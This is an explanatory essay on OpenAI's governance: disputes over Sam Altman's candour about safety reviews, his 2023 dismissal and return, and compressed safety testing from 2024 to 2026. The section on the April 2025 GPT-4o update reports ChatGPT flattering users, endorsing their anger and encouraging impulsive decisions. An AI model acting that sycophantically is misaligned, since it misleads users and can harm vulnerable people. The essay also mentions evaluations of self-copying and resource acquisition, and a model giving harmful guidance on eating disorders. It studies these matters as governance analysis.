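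Altman may have made an honest mistake. If the panel's methods were as slapdash as Toner said, he might have heard that its members had settled their main objections and reported this as an approval. The panel might also have approved a feature on conditions that OpenAI had not yet met. But the features were controversial, so he had good reason to check before telling the directors that the panel had approved them, and the mistake made OpenAI's preparations look more complete than they were.

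Other incidents make it less likely that this was an isolated slip. In a 2024 interview on a TED podcast, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on multiple occasions. Farrow and Marantz describe a similar dispute from 2024 over Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars to make computer chips. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Jan Leike, who co-led one of them, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. That dispute did not concern a model release, and "looped in" can mean less than "approved". Still, in both disputes Altman reportedly presented a safety group as more supportive than it was.

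Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) and OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) cover Altman's general defence of his honesty at the trial. That defence does not explain why he named three approvals when the panel had given one. The panel's minutes or his notes for the meeting could show whether he had reason to believe what he said.

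### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the TED interview, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported the same claim. Altman said that week that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events.

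Toner must have meant the outside directors when she said "we". Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also sat on the board, and they are very unlikely to have learned about their own product from Twitter. So the gap in information was between the directors who worked at OpenAI and those who were supposed to oversee it.

Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported Toner's account at the trial, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit. But Toner, who has no such tie to Musk, had said much the same two years earlier.

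The two women's accounts may differ on timing. The newspaper places Zilis's remark while OpenAI was preparing the launch, which would mean some outside directors knew about it in advance. But her words make more sense if she was complaining afterwards, because directors who had discussed a launch beforehand could not easily say there had been no communication about it.

OpenAI may not have broken any rule here. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers already had access to similar models. The Deployment Safety Board's thresholds concerned what a model could do, and adding a chat interface did not change that much. But the release increased the number of users, which soon exceeded a hundred million, and competitors hurried to release chatbots of their own. A rule triggered by new capabilities would not have covered either effect.

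The directors' complaint is therefore mainly about a gap in the rules. Outside directors responsible for a mission to benefit humanity could reasonably expect to hear about a new public product before its launch, but it is unclear whether any written rule required OpenAI to tell them. Many people at OpenAI also considered the launch minor, which is a more ordinary reason for not telling the directors than a wish to conceal it. Showing that Altman concealed the launch would require evidence that he expected the directors to object and kept quiet for that reason.

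Telling the board beforehand probably would not have changed anything, either. Zilis described alarm about the lack of communication, not a belief that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release. Neither she nor Toner has identified a fact that would have stopped the release, whereas the Rogers Commission did for the Challenger launch.

### Murati, Kwon and GPT-4 Turbo

In a recorded deposition that jurors watched on May 6, 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed this was true, she replied, "No" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

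The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents. OpenAI announced it in November 2023. Hagey had named the model in her article the year before the trial, and Sutskever had described the dispute in a memo for the directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

"Jason" was Jason Kwon, then general counsel and later chief strategy officer. After talking to Altman, Murati asked Kwon about the exemption, and his answer did not match what Altman had told her. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, Kwon said he had never told Altman the model was exempt. Murati said GPT-4 Turbo then went through the review.

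According to Piedmont Exedra, Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, gave the jury a different version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits, to assume that this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about how directors should respond and adds no evidence about whether the review took place. Murati is the better source on that because she, unlike Molo, was involved.

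Murati could testify directly about what each man had told her, but she knew what they had said to each other only from them. Kwon might have said that the rules were unclear, or that a variant of a model already reviewed might not need another review, and Altman might have mistaken this for permission. It was reasonable to ask whether a review was needed, because the panel's thresholds concerned capabilities and a cheaper version of GPT-4 might not have crossed a new one. Even thezvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, writes that skipping the review "was not crazy". But if Kwon had not decided the question, Altman was wrong to tell Murati that he had.

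Murati's account is more credible because she testified under penalty of perjury and had opposed the way the directors handled Altman's dismissal in November 2023. According to Khaleej Times, she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman honest and candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused a long time before answering, "Not always." She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI, but Hagey's sources had described the same dispute a year before she testified. Murati may have been one of those sources, so the earlier report does not necessarily confirm her testimony.

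If Murati is right, someone gave a senior executive false information about a safety rule, and the review went ahead only because she chose to check with Kwon. A less careful executive, or one who trusted Altman more, might have accepted the exemption, and the panel would have had no reason to know it had missed a model. The outside directors played no part in this and learned of the dispute later, from Sutskever.

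### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said that the independent directors had asked for the resulting 52-page memo, and that the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo. He sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

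Farrow and Marantz describe a larger collection of about seventy pages of Slack messages. The difference may come from how people counted, since Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman. The journalists also obtained notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026) and found no single item that would settle the matter. Some of the complaints concerned safety reviews, but many were about management, such as offering two people the same job.

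The memo adds little to Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo because she was its source, and all the screenshots in that section came from her. In the deposition, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. When Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," although he had thought at the time that he did.

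Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and added that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose money if what he said damaged the company. He is therefore less likely to have exaggerated, but his testimony is still weaker where he lacked firsthand knowledge.

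The memo is better evidence of what the directors had been told by November 2023 than of what Altman had done. By then the outside directors also had their own experiences with India, the GPT-4 approvals and ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" at the trial. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

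Those doubts made it more important for the directors to investigate independently. They could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman, or asked the Deployment Safety Board for a list of its decisions. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that they speak to several colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, who might confirm or correct parts of it. Two years later, Sutskever did not know whether they had.

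## The dismissal of Sam Altman and its reversal

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They had the legal power to do so, yet he was chief executive again within five days. This is the most public test so far of whether an AI company's directors can act on their own judgement when they have full legal control.

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them, which affected their oversight of every release. No single model release was given as the reason, either in the board's announcement or in later testimony.

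### The case against Altman

In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman (its chairman), Sutskever, and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors, including Zilis, had left earlier that year. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of six is four, so Sutskever and the independent directors could remove Altman only if they all agreed.

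Sutskever had been thinking about dismissing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three, and the majority Sutskever had waited for would have been lost.

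The directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman, including his inaccurate account of the GPT-4 safety approvals. Sutskever's memo added many more accusations, but he had checked few of them. One was that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people the memo named.

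Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors may also have hurried because they feared that Altman would find out. A director who received the memos said that Sutskever "was terrified" of anyone else seeing them (Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*).

### Five days in November

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four directors signed a document on Thursday, November 16, that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call the next day, minutes before the public did.

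In its announcement that Friday, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for dismissing Altman. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example and mentioned no product. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

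Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Farrow and Marantz describe lawyers working near his bedroom while investors, executives and a crisis-communications specialist, Chris Lehane, joined by phone and video. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Altman has said he was at first unwilling to return. thezvi doubts this, because the New Yorker's account shows Altman organising from the first day.

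Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his own answer was "definitely" no.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea. He remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. He said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify, and that the talks ended almost at once.

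On Sunday the board told staff that it stood by its decision. In a new statement, it wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati, still interim chief executive, told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name on the statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had explained why he couldn't be chief executive, and that they wanted to install someone else that night. The directors chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

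On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group and would offer jobs to OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within days, more than 750 of about 770 employees had signed, including Murati, the first signatory, and Sutskever. They criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and objected that the board had replaced Murati after only two days.

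On Tuesday, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first. In return for leaving, the departing directors obtained an outside investigation of the allegations against Altman.

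They had also wanted a new board that could oversee the investigation independently, but Altman helped choose its members. In a text message to Nadella, he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley later testified that when the board had considered Taylor for a seat earlier, she had worried about his deference to Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

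### What the board could not control

The board had the legal power to appoint a chief executive or stop a release, but it could not stop employees from resigning, and most of the company's value was in their knowledge. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, could offer them the money and computing power to continue their work elsewhere.

Without Microsoft's offer, employees who resigned in protest would have had to find new jobs separately and might have ended up at competing companies. The offer let them leave together and keep the same leaders. This made the letter's threat to resign much more believable, although nobody knows how many signers would have left. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had been prepared to pay up to $29 billion to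 bring over Altman and others.

Employees also had money at stake. The Information reported that the dismissal endangered a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares, so that they could put the mission ahead of profit, but their staff had a strong financial interest in the company's continued growth. Directors who acted against that interest could lose the workforce even if they won every board vote.

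Some employees signed to save their work or stay with colleagues, rather than for money or out of trust in Altman. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter shows how little support the board had left, but not how many employees believed that Altman had been honest with the board.

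Microsoft had made it possible for OpenAI's researchers to build similar models for an ordinary corporation, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over what they released. Toner's answer to the executives makes sense if the choice is between a dangerous company and no company, but a board willing to let OpenAI collapse still risked this third outcome.

People disagree about whether Microsoft meant to pressure the board. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI* reported that Musk alleged Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup", while Nadella said he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to leave. Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but The American Bazaar reported his testimony that he had needed to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return. Whatever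 he intended, his offer put pressure on the directors because it left employees with little to lose if they carried out their threat to leave.

Murati was also working to reverse the decision. She hoped that Nadella could "help undo this", and early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". She then asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk).

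### The reasons they gave under oath

In the first days, safety looked like the main issue. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to sell AI products and how to limit the harm. In their testimony in 2025 and 2026, the participants gave more weight to honesty and management.

Toner said that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and that the directors had acted on a pattern of problems with Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. She said the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns, and that what he and Murati reported had materially strengthened the board's case.

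McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour. She had also heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. Her testimony comes closest to giving safety as a reason for the dismissal. She doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when, for AI safety, "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

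According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Sutskever testified that behaviour like Altman's did not serve "any grand goal", such as building safe AGI. This connects his complaints about management with safety, because executives who cannot trust one another will find it harder to agree on whether a model is ready. But he did not identify any model that he thought the company should have held back.

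Murati was the most explicit about her motives. She called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. In September 2022 she had given him a written list of complaints about constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to reach $100 million in revenue, with suggested fixes. She told the New Yorker that everything she later shared with the board was accurate.

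Her behaviour looks contradictory, since she supplied much of the evidence and then led the petition. She may have wanted the directors to correct Altman rather than remove him. She had wanted him to stay, and after the dismissal she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to The Standard. She may also have been under pressure. Someone with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had warned her his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman did not recall saying this.

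Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News. He compared his return to running back into a burning building, and said he had insisted on a stable board that "would work with me". That condition is awkward because the old directors had accused him of resisting oversight, though a new chief executive might reasonably ask for the same thing.

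People on a call after the dismissal told Farrow and Marantz that the directors had pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. He reportedly answered, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he would go on lying. Altman said he did not remember the exchange but might have meant that he tries to unify people. His reported answer helps explain why the directors did not expect him to change, though it does not establish whether he deceived them.

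### What WilmerHale found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale concluded that the previous directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to, so the two conclusions are compatible. The firm also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. These findings are consistent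 with Sutskever's description of a rushed process, but hard to reconcile with the "deliberative" review described in the original announcement.

According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Taylor and Summers later cited this finding against Toner and McCauley. But the directors had lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety approvals for GPT-4. The review therefore rules out a dispute over a dangerous product as the cause, but leaves open whether the directors could have relied on Altman if they had needed to assess such a product.

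WilmerHale also found that the November 17 announcement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. The directors therefore gave their real reason, which may or may not have been justified. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the lawyers thought Altman had misled anyone. The summary contains no findings on the Indian test of GPT-4, the three enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about the investigation of Altman, whom its board had already rehired. According to the New Yorker, employees and executives had expected a full written report and were surprised that none was released. Altman said that the directors who joined later had heard the details orally, but someone involved disputed that. A full report could have shown which accusations the lawyers had checked against documents and which depended on Murati's word.

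### A weak structure or a badly handled dismissal

Toner and McCauley came to think that no company could govern itself under pressure to make a profit. Others blame the directors, arguing that the board's power to dismiss Altman was sound but that they used it clumsily. The board largely controlled how it explained the decision, how it prepared, and whom it warned.

The board's explanation was a serious mistake. Employees lost a popular chief executive a few weeks before a chance to sell shares, and the board gave them one vague sentence, so Altman's allies gave their own account. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft first wondered whether there had been fraud, a security problem or an ethical violation. The directors could at least have described the GPT-4 approvals, which Toner had checked against records. They may have kept quiet to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit, but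 they had to persuade hundreds of people to stay.

More detail might still not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the accusations better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. Murati told Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. Neither has since withdrawn the central complaints, and both said they feared for the company's survival. Their conduct is the best evidence for the structural view, because it shows that people can believe the charges against a chief executive and still want him back if they expect the company to collapse without him. By Sunday the facts no longer settled the matter even for people who knew them, so a fuller statement on Friday would have had to prevent that fear from spreading.

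The case against the directors is stronger on preparation. They announced their "utmost confidence" in Murati without securing her public support. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve only if the board could legitimise its decision, and never understood how much her own support would help to legitimise it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." But if so much depended on Murati, the directors needed her agreement before they signed. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so the board also had no plan for a revolt.

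The directors could have hired investigators first, as their successors did, or put Altman on leave while someone checked the memo. But either step might have alerted him to the inquiry and given him time to win over a director or gather support. The speed of his campaign that weekend shows that this fear was reasonable. A board that can investigate its chief executive only in secret is structurally weak, though this board made the weakness worse by investigating so little.

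Microsoft received no warning of the dismissal. Nadella testified that a director should have called him, as the head of OpenAI's largest investor and partner, and described the board's conduct as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. A call shortly before the announcement would have sacrificed little secrecy and might have given the directors a few more days, although Nadella might have asked for a delay or told Altman. The call would not have changed Microsoft's interests. The company's products depended on OpenAI's models, it worried about its customers, and it could afford to hire the whole staff.

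Better preparation could therefore have improved the board's chances, especially if Murati had publicly taken its side. But the directors would still have needed the consent of people who had no legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. Employees and Microsoft would have had much less to accept if the board had only held back one model. Employees would have kept their jobs, shares and chief executive, and Microsoft would have kept the models it already used. Kolter's committee later requested two delays, and neither led to a public revolt.

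## Launch dates and safety testing at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

After Altman's return as chief executive, OpenAI had to decide several times whether to hold back a release, which usually means missing a launch date. These decisions involved GPT-4o, later models that testers had only days to examine, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Staff or advisers objected each time. Their objections could affect whether or when the product came out, or only how the company handled the next one.

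### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that handles sound and images as well as text. The release was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework. At the time, the framework barred the company from deploying a model that scored "high" in any of four risk categories until safeguards had lowered the score to "medium".

Three people told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

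The party is weak evidence, because companies plan launches in advance and the staff who complained expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A representative of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". Both sides therefore accept that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough.

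The representative also described a fallback plan that he had agreed on with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. Under this plan, a bad result could change which model OpenAI released without changing the launch date. The plan works for a clear danger that shows up quickly, but it helps much less with an ambiguous result that needs another month of work, because nobody would have firm grounds for switching models.

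GPT-4o was far from the threshold that would have blocked its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, the model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 1% of professional ones. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and acquire resources. Persuasion was the only risk category rated above the lowest level, and the Safety Advisory Group called it "borderline medium". In three of twelve comparisons, articles and chatbots made with GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions more than professional human writing did, but they did not do so overall.

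So OpenAI probably didn't release anything dangerous by rushing. It is less clear whether a week of testing would have been enough for a model closer to being too dangerous to release. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, did their assessments only after the text version was out, too late to affect its launch.

OpenAI held back some of the sound and video features for more safety work, and outside testers kept examining the voice version until late June. The employees' complaints about the text version did not change the decision or the date, but they did affect the company's stated plans for later releases. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

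### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days for testing that had once taken months. It cited eight people familiar with the process, according to the text that Goldbach reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. People familiar with the matter blamed competition, and one o3 tester called the haste "reckless".

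The comparison may overstate the change, since it covers the whole testing period for GPT-4 but the time given to only some of o3's testers. But METR made a similar complaint under its own name. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. METR expected that the model would have performed better with more effort from testers.

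OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had cut the time needed. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for dangers that testers already know to look for, because software can run prepared tasks much faster than people can, but it is a poor one for dangers that nobody has written a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Later testers could build on that work, so a similar search might now be quicker, but the next model might have different dangerous abilities.

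Two of the complaints were about which versions of its models OpenAI tested, not how quickly it tested them. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions, for instance by training a model further on virology data to see how much it could help someone make a virus more transmissible. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. OpenAI said that there was no agreed method for such tests and that it was confident in its own. It had also run some safety tests on versions that it later updated before release. OpenAI called the tested versions "basically identical" to the final models, but outsiders could not check this without access to both.

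Within days of the article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It no longer tracked persuasion, the one category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low", and it dropped the tests of fine-tuned models (models given this kind of extra training), Fortune (2025) reported. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading of deception a mistake. A researcher from outside OpenAI thought the company could reasonably handle persuasion through its terms of service, partly because it is hard to measure before release. OpenAI is very unlikely to have rewritten the framework in response to an article only a few days old, but the new version did withdraw a promise about testing fine-tuned models that the company's practice had not matched.

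According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the three remaining categories. OpenAI released the model that month, and the testers' objections did not change the release date. There is little sign that the extra time promised after GPT-4o lasted. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models, often through a single connection with usage limits that they shared with other testers. Axios was describing the industry as a whole and did not say which companies these testers worked with.

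### The update that flattered its users

Two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT praised bad ideas, endorsed people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of the decision to release it.

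The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some staff had earlier warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

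Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and the like. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

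Before a launch, OpenAI has expert testers talk to the model and judge its manner, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. The company describes its choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model.

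OpenAI and three of its employees differ on how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was left out of the formal test results. The decision-makers may then have read "felt off" in a summary, while the people who wrote it meant something much more specific.

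OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and it reached all users on Friday. Complaints came at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Altman said that version, from late March, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to it anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

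### A measured benefit and an unmeasured worry

OpenAI weighed good numbers against a bad feeling, and the numbers won. A little arithmetic helps to show where this went wrong. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the testers are right, *L* is the loss if they are right and the update goes out anyway, and *c* is the cost of waiting while someone looks into their worry. Launching at once carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If the check reliably finds a real fault, it is worth waiting whenever

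*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

If a bad launch would do ten times as much harm as a week's delay, then waiting is justified whenever the chance that the testers are right is above one in ten. The update's benefit enters the formula only through *c*, which includes the benefit lost during the wait, because a good update would still come out a week later. High scores in the A/B test were therefore a reason to launch eventually, but gave little reason to launch before anyone had investigated the testers' concerns.

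The scores also gave very little information about *p*. OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers people preferred, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. The model would be expected to score well whether it had learned to flatter or had really improved. Since good scores were about equally likely in both cases, they should have left the testers' worry as strong as before.

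Daily return was also an ambiguous measure, because a rise could be good or bad news. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

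There is a fair case for OpenAI's decision. If its testers find something off about most updates, *p* is small, and the company has not said how often their earlier doubts proved right. A vague feeling is also hard to check. If the check is slow or unreliable, it might delay good updates for no reason, and then the benefit does belong in the calculation. Most importantly, OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly, which made *L* smaller than it would be for a model whose weights anyone could download.

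The possible loss went well beyond embarrassment, even for a model that the company could withdraw. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The April update was live for only a few days and cannot account for most of these cases, and it is difficult to know what the chatbot contributed to any one of them.

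In effect, OpenAI gave weight to a concern only if a test confirmed it. There was no such test for sycophancy, so concerns about it carried no weight, however well founded. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position the night before the Challenger launch.

OpenAI launched the April update on the planned date despite the testers' objection, and users later got it withdrawn. The objection did lead OpenAI to change its rules. The company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update even without a test score to support them. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and promised to announce even small updates.

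The old incentives remained. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, validated users less, and some of them found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Adult mode

That same month Altman announced on X that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, when it had far less consumer business to lose. The year before, its staff had argued over Replika, an app built on the company's technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model dealt with eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that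 it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The objectors prevailed, and OpenAI and Replika parted ways.

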